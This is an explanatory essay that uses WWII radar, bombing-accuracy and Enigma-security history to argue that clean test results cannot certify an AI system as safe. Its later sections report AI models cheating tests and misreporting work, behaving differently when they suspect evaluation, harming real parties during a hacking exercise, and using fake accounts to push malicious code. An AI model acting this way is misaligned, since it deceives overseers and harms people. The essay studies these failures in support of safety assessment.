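The Royal Air Force eventually became worried enough about missed radar echoes to call in a psychologist. National Academies Press' *Vigilance and Target Detection* says that well-trained and motivated observers, watching for U-boats on long flights over the Bay of Biscay, missed more echoes the longer they watched. Noyes, in *Vigilance human supervisory control potted history*, says that radar operators had been working eight-hour shifts. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) write in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that Norman Mackworth received a commission in 1943 to find out what was going wrong.

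Mackworth moved the problem into a laboratory, where he controlled when signals occurred and so knew how many the observers missed. Shalev describes the apparatus in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white face in equal steps, one every second. Occasionally it jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to report it. Shalev gives the rate as twelve double jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about twelve per half-hour. At either rate, at least 99 of every 100 movements were single steps.

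Some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between. Detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes, then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour watch. Performance recovered fully after the break. In another version, Mackworth showed participants a second display on which an aircraft seemed to enter a danger zone and told them to expect more signals there, but this made no difference.

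Mackworth also tried a telephone call halfway through the two hours to encourage the participant to try harder. Shalev reports a sharp improvement when the message came. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, attributes this to the interruption, since urging people to be especially attentive had no effect by itself. It also reports that telling people how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline. Mackworth could give them that information because he had planted the signals, but nobody aboard an aircraft over the Bay of Biscay could have told an operator what he had just missed.

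Psychologists argued over what caused the decline in detections, and the threshold example shows why. An observer who becomes more cautious and raises the threshold from 2 to 3 detects 50% of targets instead of 84%. An observer who stays at 2 but becomes less sensitive, so that a target's average signal drops from 3 to 2, also detects 50%. But over twenty minutes of the clock, with about 1,200 movements, the cautious observer would raise about two false alarms and the less sensitive one about 27.

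Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found in 1963 that observers had become more cautious. In the same year, Jane Mackworth and a colleague found a loss of sensitivity. A third possibility is that people stop looking for a while, which reduces both correct reports and false alarms. The National Academies chapter concludes that caution often explains the decline, and that sensitivity itself seems to fall mainly in very demanding tasks. The 2025 review reports new doubts about how much sensitivity declines at all.

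The evidence is less clear than the fame of the clock suggests. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, compared 37 studies and found that people's detection of simple stationary signals declined quickly but only slightly, with essentially all of the loss in about the first 35 minutes. The loss was larger for moving signals, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes. None of the studies fully met his standards. Most gave people too little practice and never measured how well they could detect the signal when fresh, and false alarms were often so rare that estimates of sensitivity could be badly wrong. Even in a laboratory, where the experimenter knew every right answer, it was easier to show that people missed signals than to explain why.

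### Opana, 7 December 1941

An operator could also detect a target correctly and have someone else misread it. The US Army set up a mobile radar at Opana Point, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, on 20 November 1941, according to Monmouth Timeline. At 7.02 a.m. on 7 December the two privates operating it, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, saw an echo from 132 miles away. Lockard, quoted in Microwave Journal, recalled that it was "the largest group I had ever seen on the oscilloscope". The echo was so strong that he wondered at first whether it was a flight at all. After some checks for a malfunction, Elliott telephoned the information centre, where the staff who plotted reports on a map had just gone to breakfast.

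The call reached Lieutenant Kermit Tyler at about 7.20. Tyler knew that a flight of American B-17 bombers was due from California, assumed that the radar had found them, and told the privates not to worry. The attack on Pearl Harbor began shortly before eight.

The set and its operators had done very well by the standard of a test flight, finding aircraft at long range and giving almost an hour's warning. But in a test flight the aircraft's identity is already known, and Tyler had to decide whose aircraft these were. In Turing's terms, an echo about as likely to come from American bombers as from Japanese ones was worth close to zero decibans. The echo's size was a better clue, since about a dozen B-17s were due and the first Japanese wave had more than 180 aircraft. Tyler needed a way to identify the aircraft, such as a device aboard friendly ones that returned a recognisable signal to the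 radar, and a more sensitive receiver would not have given him that.

### Attacks on the measurement

Pilots on test flights were trying to help the people reading the radar screen, whereas an enemy was trying to defeat them. This difference also matters for AI models that behave differently when they are being tested.

On the night of 11 February 1942 the German battleships *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* and the cruiser *Prinz Eugen* left Brest, on the French Atlantic coast, and headed home through the English Channel. German coastal stations had been jamming British radar for some time, gradually increasing the interference so that British operators would mistake it for atmospheric disturbance and get used to it. British pilots sighted the ships late the next morning, when they were already nearing the Strait of Dover, and all three reached German waters.

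Gradual jamming works because an operator judges what is normal from recent experience. Suppose interference doubles the spread of both curves in the earlier example, from 1 to 2. To keep false alarms at the usual 2.3%, the operator has to raise the threshold from 2 to 4, and detections fall from 84% to 31%. If the spread triples, the threshold goes to 6 and detections fall to 16%. The false alarm rate stays the same, so someone who watches only that rate will think the set is working as well as ever. A friendly ship at a known distance could have exposed the problem, because its echo would have become harder to pick out as the jamming increased.

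On the night of 24 July 1943, British bombers used a more conspicuous method over Hamburg, dropping bundles of metal strips code-named Window. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) defines Window as tinfoil that imitated the echoes of aircraft and confused radars on the ground. Each strip was about half as long as the waves of the German radars that directed guns, searchlights and night fighters, so a thin piece of foil returned a surprisingly strong echo. Wilkins had calculated the same effect for a bomber's wings.

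The bombers lost 12 of 791 aircraft, about 1.5%, a low figure for a raid on a major German city at that stage of the war. Raising the threshold could not help the German operators. If a cloud of foil gives the same average signal as a bomber, a threshold that lets through half the bombers' echoes also lets through half the foil's, and d′ between the two is zero.

The German operators knew at once that something was wrong because their screens had filled with echoes. They could start looking for a remedy the next day, whereas the operators on the Channel coast had seen little reason to look for one. The foil drifted with the wind while the bombers flew at more than 200 miles an hour, so German engineers later adapted some of their radars to tell the two apart by speed.

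## Wartime work whose success could not be seen

Unlike the German radar operators at Hamburg, who could see that something was wrong, people in other wartime jobs failed for months or years without knowing it. In the summer of 1941, British bomber crews reported attacking targets at night that most of them had not come near. German cipher experts repeatedly investigated Enigma's security and declared it sound while Bletchley Park was reading the traffic.

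### Where the bombs fell

At the start of the war, the Royal Air Force relied on crews' accounts of what they had bombed at night and had no independent way to check them. By 1941 the Air Ministry was fitting cameras under bombers to get better evidence. *Photography by Night*, a February 1941 newspaper article on Papers Past, describes the equipment. The aircraft dropped a flare bomb to light up the ground, and an electrically controlled camera took the picture. Because the release of the bombs triggered the camera, the photograph recorded roughly where the aircraft had been when it attacked.

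Lord Cherwell, Churchill's chief scientific adviser, had a young economist named David Bensusan-Butt go through the pictures. Butt compared 633 photographs from June and July 1941 with what the crews had claimed. War History Online's *Revealing the Ineffectiveness of Early British Night-Bombing Raids* adds that they came from more than a hundred raids on 48 targets. It also quotes a Cabinet paper on the same period, in which the Air Force said that "a large proportion" of its bombs were hitting their targets. Butt's report, which began to circulate on 18 August, gave these figures for aircraft whose crews said they had attacked:

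| Target or conditions | Share that came within five miles of the target |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| New moon | 1 in 15 |

Five miles was a generous standard. A circle of that radius covers about 78 square miles, so a bomb could land in a field and still count as a success. The table also excludes crews who never claimed to have found the target, so the success rate among all bombers sent out was even lower.

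The crews believed what they reported. They were six times as likely to be near the target under a full moon as under a new one, which suggests that most of those who missed it were lost. In the dark, a navigator had to calculate the aircraft's position from its speed, heading and an estimate of the wind. An error of 15 miles an hour in the wind estimate would put the aircraft 30 miles out after two hours. If the crew saw fires or gunfire below at about the expected time, they had good reason to think they had arrived. They dropped their bombs, saw explosions and flew home. All of this could happen as easily over the wrong town, so a crew could fly many raids without getting better at finding the right one.

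Some officers already knew how hard it was to navigate at night, but senior commanders argued that Butt's statistics were faulty. They could fairly have asked whether the aircraft with cameras were typical, but post-war studies supported Butt, finding that 49% of the bombs dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 had fallen in open country. At the time, the commanders responded by commissioning another report. The Directorate of Bombing Operations studied the damage that German bombers had done to British cities and calculated that 4,000 British bombers could destroy 43 German towns. This calculation estimated the damage bombs would do once they landed on a town, whereas Butt had asked whether crews could find the town.

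The photographs also could not show how much bombing contributed to the war, and scientists continued to disagree about it. In February 1942 the physiologist A. V. Hill, by then a Member of Parliament, told the House of Commons that "most of the bombs we drop hit nothing of importance". The same month, the Air Force received orders to bomb whole areas of cities. In March, Cherwell argued for this policy because crews who could not hit a factory could still destroy the homes around it. Henry Tizard replied that Cherwell was counting on 10,000 bombers when 7,000 was more likely, and that only a quarter of the bombs would land on target. Patrick Blackett, the Navy's chief scientist, thought Cherwell's estimate of the results was 600 per cent too high. The Cabinet asked a judge, John Singleton, to look into it. In May he concluded that if Russia held out, Germany was unlikely to withstand 12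 or 18 months of continuous and increasing bombing, but Germany fought on for three years.

The Air Force could now measure bombing accuracy, though, which was a narrower matter. According to Bomber Command Museum's *Raid Report General Comments*, plots of the photographs began to appear in the reports on night raids in September 1942. Commanders used these plots to see where crews had been and to judge new navigation equipment and tactics by their results. Radio aids, ground-mapping radar, and a specialist force that led the way to the target all made bombing more accurate.

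Alignment researchers can sometimes check past results, as Butt did with the Air Force's photographs from bombing raids. If a company keeps a record of what its AI model did on a programming task, someone can check whether the model solved the problem or only wrote that it had. But records like these cannot show what a future model will do when it has a chance to cause serious damage, because the model has not done it yet.

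### Four suspicious incidents

Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German U-boats, suspected in 1941 that the British knew where his boats were. On 16 September he noted in the U-boat Archive's *F.d.U./B.d.U.'s War Log* (1941), a translation of the U-boat command's daily record, that convoys were avoiding his patrol lines. He thought the enemy must be learning their positions by "methods as yet undiscovered by us". He assumed the leak was not in his communications, because he had recently cut the number of people who knew the positions and added a cipher for map references. On 28 September he learned that a British submarine had turned up at a remote bay in the Cape Verde Islands where U-boats were meeting. He wrote that this was unlikely to be an accident, and that either the cipher material was compromised or security had been breached in some other way.

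The Naval War Staff had already assured him that penetration of the cipher "does not come into question", but had also opened an investigation. The Naval Submarine League's *U-Boat Crypto Security, October, 1941*, a digest of an article by the historian Timothy Mulligan, explains how the investigators dealt with four incidents.

A British message placed U-boats in the southern Atlantic while they were still on their way there. The investigators noted that the boats had used their radios west of Spain and that one had sunk a tanker on the way. The British could therefore have located them through sightings at sea and direction-finding, which means taking bearings on a radio signal from several stations. The investigators thought a single submarine was unlikely to be a trap for three U-boats at the Cape Verde meeting, and that it had probably been checking places where they might refuel. But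 they did notice that one of the U-boats had named the bay in a radio message.

The German investigators also considered whether the British might have obtained an Enigma machine by capturing a supply ship and a submarine, U-570. But both crews had time to destroy their most important code books, and without those the British would need a great deal of trial and error, with "little probability of success". The last incident was a British order that routed ships around an area where U-boats were patrolling, which the investigators attributed to sightings, air reconnaissance, direction-finding and good staff work.

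Each explanation was plausible, but by October the British were reading U-boat messages about 26 hours after the Germans sent them, and all fifteen Allied convoys that month evaded the patrol lines.

The investigators asked whether each incident could have happened without codebreaking. Turing would have asked how much more likely each incident was if the British were reading the cipher. Suppose each was twice as likely in that case. One incident would then provide about three decibans of evidence, too little to alarm anyone, but all four would provide twelve and multiply the odds by 16. An investigator who began with odds of 1 to 10 that the cipher had been broken would end at 1.6 to 1 in favour. One who began at 1 to 1,000 would end at about 1 to 60 and might reasonably do nothing. Even this calculation is too simple, because the incidents were not independent, and excellent British direction-finding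 could explain several of them at once.

The Allies also tried to keep each incident from suggesting that they had broken German codes. Ratcliff explains in *Delusions of Intelligence* that Allied commanders could act on a decrypted message only if they had a second source as a cover story, such as a direction-finding fix or a prisoner's interrogation. When German investigators found an innocent explanation, the Allies had often arranged it.

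### Why the experts started out so confident

The German experts' confidence came largely from theory. The Army Security Agency's *Notes on German High Level Cryptography and Cryptanalysis* (1946), an American study based partly on interrogations of captured cryptographers, shows that the Germans understood most of Enigma's weaknesses. One of them, Otto Buggisch, noted that some wheels moved too seldom, that there were too few wheels, and that operators could not rewire the reflector. But the people who studied the machine's security never had real messages to work on, so they did not learn how many cribs a determined enemy could find in ordinary traffic, or what engineers might build to exploit them.

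A colleague named Pietsch calculated that Enigma was safe for up to 20,000 letters a day, but his calculation covered only the attacks he knew about. Another colleague, Fricke, saw no pressing need for a reflector that operators could rewire, because "the plugboard was the real safeguard", but Turing and Welchman had designed the bombe to get around the plugboard. When the German Air Force introduced such a reflector in the spring of 1945, the bombes could no longer cope with it.

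The Germans had proof that somebody had broken Enigma. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a study for the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes how they found decrypted messages after conquering Poland in 1939. They identified a weakness in how operators enciphered the setting for each message, but doubted that the Poles had used it, because "either a special deciphering machine was required, or a lengthy Hollerith operation", meaning a long job on punched-card equipment. The Poles had built a special machine. The Germans changed the procedure in 1940, increased the number of plug-board connections and stopped worrying.

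In 1943 or 1944 two captured Polish officers confirmed that Poland had read Enigma before the war. Pietsch went to question them but, as Buggisch recalled, did not bother to get details of the method. The officers said a German change had stopped the Poles, and the Germans concluded that there was no current threat. But closing one way in was no evidence that there wasn't another, and Bletchley was by then relying on cribs, which the change did not affect.

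More warnings came in August 1943. German military intelligence forwarded a report from an agent in the US Navy Department that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats. The German Navy also found that, during part of that month, Allied forces had visited every one of its rendezvous at sea. It blamed radar and treason. The radar explanation was plausible because it was partly true, as Allied aircraft were now hunting U-boats with the ten-centimetre sets. After the war, Dönitz still gave radar as the reason for his losses.

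No single office had all the evidence. Meyer reports that the Navy apparently knew nothing of the Polish decrypts, while the armed forces' own cipher experts did not know about the agent. According to *German Cryptologic Effort*, the high command did not try to give one agency authority over the security of all ciphers until the autumn of 1944.

By February 1943 a German manufacturer was ready to produce a new kind of wheel with adjustable notches, which the Army Security Agency thought would probably have ended the daily reading of Enigma. But Meyer says that officials kept putting off a decision on the new wheel because they still considered the machine secure.

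In 1944 the German Navy finally asked someone to attack Enigma. Lieutenant Hans-Joachim Frowein took a few months to devise a method that used a 25-letter crib and 70,000 punched cards. Ten sorting machines could have tested one crib in about a day. Frowein received a medal, and the Navy made some changes, which the Army Security Agency judged almost useless. If the Navy had given several people the same task in 1940, it might have learned in time that the cipher was unsafe. But a failed attack would not have proved the cipher safe, because someone else might still have found a way to break it.

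### Breaking a cipher and certifying one

A codebreaker needs only one attack that works and can prove it works by producing readable German, while someone who certifies a cipher has to show that every possible attack fails, including those that nobody on their side has thought of.

Tests help the defender, though less than one might hope. Suppose a defender thinks a cipher has a 50% chance of having a fatal weakness, and that a team of testers would have a 30% chance of finding the weakness if it exists. If the team finds it, the defender knows the cipher is unsafe. If the team finds nothing, the probability of a weakness falls only to about 41%. More teams would lower it further, but each would lower it by less if they all trained at the same school and overlooked the same things.

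The defender can also watch for signs that an enemy is reading the traffic. In 1970 Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the German Navy's codebreaking service, still insisted that the Allies had not regularly read Enigma. Ratcliff reports that Bonatz thought the Allies would have boasted about it and that his own service would have seen signs of it in the Allied messages it deciphered. The British government admitted in 1974 that the Allies had regularly read Enigma.

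American codebreakers had reasoned similarly during the war. One wartime paper, which the NSA later released, argued that US cipher machines were safe because "not a shred of evidence" of a break had appeared in any decrypted German message. It also recorded colleagues' objection that the Germans might strictly require such secrets to be sent only by wire, where the Allies could not intercept them. A related paper in the NSA's archive argued that if the Germans were reading high-grade American messages, they would have discovered that the Allies were reading theirs, and would have restricted what people said by radio. Its author nevertheless declined to give an opinion on how secure the American machines were in themselves.

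The Americans had better grounds for this argument than Bonatz did, because they were reading a great deal of secret German traffic. The Germans could not read the systems in which the Allies discussed their decrypts. Bonatz would have found much the same silence whether or not Enigma was secure, so by Turing's measure the silence was almost no evidence of its security.

The Allies learned from intercepted German messages that the Germans were reading the cipher the Allied navies shared for convoys. OP-20-G's *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy's codebreaking section, describes U-boat orders that contained information from Allied convoy messages. The Allies replaced the cipher in June 1943, but OP-20-G admitted that it might never have proved the leak if the Germans had followed their own rules for hiding their sources. The fullest check came after the war,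 when a British *Review of the Security of Naval Codes and Cyphers* drew on interrogations of German naval and codebreaking staff to record which systems the Germans had solved.

A developer who wants to certify an AI system is closer to the German cryptographers than to the codebreakers at Bletchley. The safety assessment that Bowkis and colleagues describe is a claim that scheming is absent. Catching a model scheming reveals a definite problem, but a clean set of tests is harder to interpret, partly because people can test so few situations.

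Developers can examine the model and run it as often as they can afford, which gives them an advantage over the Germans, who could not see inside Bletchley Park. But developers may also have a disadvantage, because a scheming model would itself be hiding the truth from its testers. Enigma was only a machine, and the people hiding the truth about it were in another country.

The Germans took precautions without proof that Enigma had been broken. Meyer argues that from 1943 they behaved as if they knew the Allies were reading it, although they suspected traitors rather than codebreaking. They spread their messages over more keys, banned sending secret orders by Enigma, and sent the orders for the 1944 Ardennes offensive by courier. Such measures limit the damage if a system is unsafe, and they can be taken before anyone knows whether it is. But the Germans also moved some of their most important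 messages to the cipher teleprinters, which they trusted completely, and Bletchley was reading traffic from those too.

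## Why passing tests does not show that an AI system is safe

German cipher experts could have tested Enigma at the start of the war by giving a team real traffic and telling it to break in. The equivalent test for an AI system would be to put it in a position to do serious harm and see whether it did. Nobody can safely run that test on a powerful model, so developers run safer ones and judge what the results imply. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this judgement can go badly wrong without anyone noticing, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work.

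### How an error could survive

The argument concerns a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of alignment research. Today's agents and human researchers study the next generation of agents and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the new agents, which then help assess the generation after that. The plan therefore needs every assessment in the chain to be right. If each had a 95% chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that ten in a row were all right would be 0.95^10, or about 60%.

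The plan could fail because the first agents were already scheming, or because nobody found a way to align the next generation, in which case the researchers would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and focus on research that looks convincing but is wrong.

Researchers therefore have to rely on proxies, such as a small model they have trained to hide a goal. If they find a method that exposes the goal, they still have to decide how far the result applies to a larger model, which might have picked up a hidden goal in some other way or might have none. That judgment is hard to supervise, and a reviewer who shares the researchers' bias will approve their mistake.

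Human researchers already make such mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those of AI agents to be harder to find. One reason is that developers train agents partly on human approval. Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents can write more than reviewers have time to read, and some of their arguments may use concepts that no reviewer can understand. If agents invent the measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect every later study that relies on it.

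Some bad reporting is already easy to find. On programming tasks that had no solution, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished in 29% of cases. The testers could count these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, so any report of success had to be false. When an agent reports that an experiment would have exposed a scheming model, testers don't know in advance whether the report is true.

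Later experiments can expose errors that reviewers missed, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that this works better in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, the correction might come only after deployment.

Bowkis and colleagues draw on the history of science, including the physicists who believed in the aether, to show that experts' judgement is systematically flawed. This premise of the argument is hard to measure in alignment research, because nobody can work out how often researchers misjudge their proxies without knowing the right answers.

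### Ten thousand clean tests

Even if testers could recognise every harmful action, they might not run enough tests to see a rare one. Suppose that a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that each test is an independent sample of ordinary use. The chance that n tests all come out clean is

(1 − p)^n.

The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a run of n tests with no failures would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

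After 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests alone cannot show that. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million uses takes about three million clean tests. A single failure among them would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests.

A failure rate of 300 in a million matters a great deal when the failure is an agent disabling the software that monitors it, though it would hardly matter for a wrong date in a history essay.

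Elaborate tests with AI agents often involve far fewer runs. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left the model connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs (21%). If the rate was the same throughout, a tester who stopped after five runs would have had about a 31% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Even if all 43 runs had been clean, the upper limit on the true rate would still have been about 7%.

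Testers can learn more about a rare danger by testing it directly than by sampling ordinary use. Suppose a dangerous situation comes up once in 100,000 uses. There is about a 90% chance that 10,000 tests drawn from ordinary use will not include it at all. But if testers build 1,000 varied examples of the situation and the model behaves well in all of them, the upper limit on its failure rate in that situation is 3 in 1,000. Failures of this kind would then occur in no more than about three of every 100 million uses. However, testers can only target situations they have thought of, just as people who certify ciphers can only check for attacks they have thought of.

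The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Ten thousand short programming exercises reveal little about how an agent will behave when it works unattended for a week on a company's computers. Repeating one exercise 10,000 times reveals even less, because the results are not independent samples of what users will ask for.

Finally, the rule assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Radar engineers could take this for granted because an aircraft reflected radio waves the same way on a test flight as on a raid, but AI developers no longer can.

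### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AISI, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't show that the model believed it was being tested or behaved differently as a result, but it leaves testers with very few cases in which they can assume that the model thought the situation was real.

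Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of its opportunities when it classifies a situation as real, and never when it classifies the situation as a test. If it classifies 96% of tests correctly, its failure rate under test is 0.04%. In 1,000 tests, the developer would expect 0.4 failures, compared with ten at a 1% failure rate, and would have about a 67% chance of seeing none. If there were none, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 0.3%, less than a third of the true rate in use.

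There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Days later, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) described putting the model in an environment built to tempt models into cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line had lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

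The experiment took a couple of days, and Peralice calls the results very tentative. Peralice chose this line because it was the most telling of several tried in earlier work. The model might have treated the line as a hint about what the user wanted, which would lower the cheating rate whether or not being tested affected the model's behavior.

Fable 5.2 did well on most of peralice's other environments. It cheated in about 10% of attempts overall, against about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. The model's account of its work was so persuasive that peralice at first thought the automatic graders had marked attempts as cheating by mistake. Peralice then looked more closely and found that the model had misreported numbers in its code. It also cheated on a programming task that peralice had taken from an ordinary benchmark as a comparison. Peralice concluded that Fable 5.2 lied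 and exploited weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. If so, a developer who looked only at the purpose-built traps would have thought the new model much more honest than it was.

Anthropic has looked for evaluation awareness inside its models as well as in what they write. In the method described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), one AI system examines a model's internal activity during each audit conversation, and another scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of conversations, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without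 that estimate, readers cannot correct the test results for evaluation awareness.

Testers cannot assume that a model behaves better when it suspects a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a July incident in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Its remarks about a simulation may therefore have been an excuse for the attack rather than the cause of it. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour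 in other companies' models. They advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think that nothing is real.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models recognizing the test. If both explanations predict the same good behavior, observing it provides zero decibans of evidence for one over the other. To distinguish between them, researchers would need a situation that the model treats as real but in which it can do no harm. Making the situation safer may also leave more clues that it is artificial.

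### What METR made of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, tries to turn evidence like this into an overall judgement about misalignment. It calls it "very unlikely" that a model is severely misaligned in all of its behaviour without the company having noticed. It bases this claim on experience with earlier Anthropic models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way the company trained the current models, and the results of its alignment tests. The report acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, and that a model's abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

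Three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

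A good result is much weaker evidence of safety if dangerous models can also pass. Suppose an assessment passes every safe model and 80% of dangerous ones. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is safe by only 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, or about one deciban. METR (2026) raised a similar concern in March about Claude Opus 4.6, questioning whether Anthropic's alignment assessment was sensitive enough given that the model might recognise tests.

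A model that cannot carry out a catastrophic plan is safe whatever it is inclined to do, but its successor may be able to carry one out. The developer could then no longer rely on limited ability as evidence of safety, and would need better evidence about the successor's inclinations.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

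Better access would help outside reviewers, but Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts it would be enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to do well on the benchmarks. She thinks the companies' safety claims are too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

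### Ten studies with one blind spot

A safety assessment has to combine many studies, and researchers can combine them incorrectly even when every study is sound. Suppose they run ten studies of a model and none finds a problem. Each study would always give that result for a safe model, but would also give it half the time for an unsafe one.

If the studies are independent, an unsafe model would come out clean in all ten with probability 0.5^10, or 1 in 1,024. That result therefore multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 1,024. Someone who started at even odds would now put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 0.1%.

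Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the studies share a flaw which makes all of them come out clean whatever the model is like. They might all use the same way of reading a model's internal activity, for instance, and it might not detect the relevant kind of goal. An unsafe model would then pass all ten with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^10 ≈ 0.101.

The clean results now multiply the odds that the model is safe by only about 10, so someone who began at even odds should put the chance that it is unsafe at about 9%. That is about ninety times the earlier figure, although the study results are the same. Further studies of the same kind would hardly lower that chance.

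| Clean studies | Factor if independent | Factor with a 10% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 32 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.9 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 10.0 |

The shared flaw limits the factor to at most 10, and five studies already bring it to 7.8. Adding a different method helps much more than adding studies. If five studies used one method and five used another, and each method had an independent 10% chance of a flaw, the combined factor would be 7.8 × 7.8, or about 61. Researchers could also investigate the flaw itself. If they reduced its chance from 10% to 1%, the original ten studies would give a factor of about 91.

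Turing's heart-failure example had the same problem, because a frail man might both sleep downstairs and die in bed. Turing could ask how often those facts went together, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not know which studies share a weakness, or how likely the weakness is. In their example, ten papers all assume the same theory of how a model's personality forms. Together the papers look like strong evidence, but they may all be wrong if the theory is wrong.

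Studies can share weaknesses because the same AI agents wrote them, their reviewers have the same biases, or the whole field uses the same methods. Comparing the studies two at a time may not reveal the connection. For example, if someone tosses two coins, then places a third heads up if the first two match and tails up if they don't, any two of the coins look independent even though any two determine the third.

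The connections can also change with a new model. Some papers might assume that models cannot deliberately influence their own training. That assumption could be true of every model the researchers studied and false of the next one, which would make all of those papers unreliable at the same time.

Among the four grounds in Anthropic's risk report, experience with earlier models counts as separate evidence only if Anthropic would have noticed severe misalignment in those models. If its auditing methods miss some kind of misalignment today, similar methods probably missed it in the earlier models. Anthropic's experiments with deliberately bad training provide more independent evidence, because the experimenters know what they tried to produce.

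Relying on a few decisive studies would make the evidence easier to combine, but someone would have to choose the studies. Bowkis and colleagues note that if an AI agent chose them, the assessment would depend on that agent's judgement. They suggest borrowing from safety engineering, where analysts draw a network of how pieces of evidence depend on each other. This makes known connections explicit but leaves out any the analysts don't know about.

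### The case for learning from failures

This would be less worrying if developers could make mistakes and try again, and several researchers think they can. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that the company can develop its safeguards "incrementally with our models". Adrià Garriga-Alonso went further and quit an AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it, because no single new model will suddenly be powerful enough to take over. His reasons are that new models need enormous investment and improve fairly slowly during training, and that progress so far has been very smooth.

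Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* turns this outlook into a procedure, named after the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers train a model and audit it in several ways, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they see a warning sign, they look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again. They keep monitoring the model after release and repeat the process if a problem appears. *Putting up Bumpers* does not assume that any one method is reliable, but it argues that half a dozen good ones would catch a dangerously misaligned model of roughly human ability. To escape them all, such a model would have to hide its intentions in both its writing and its internal activity, and tell real opportunities from many staged ones.

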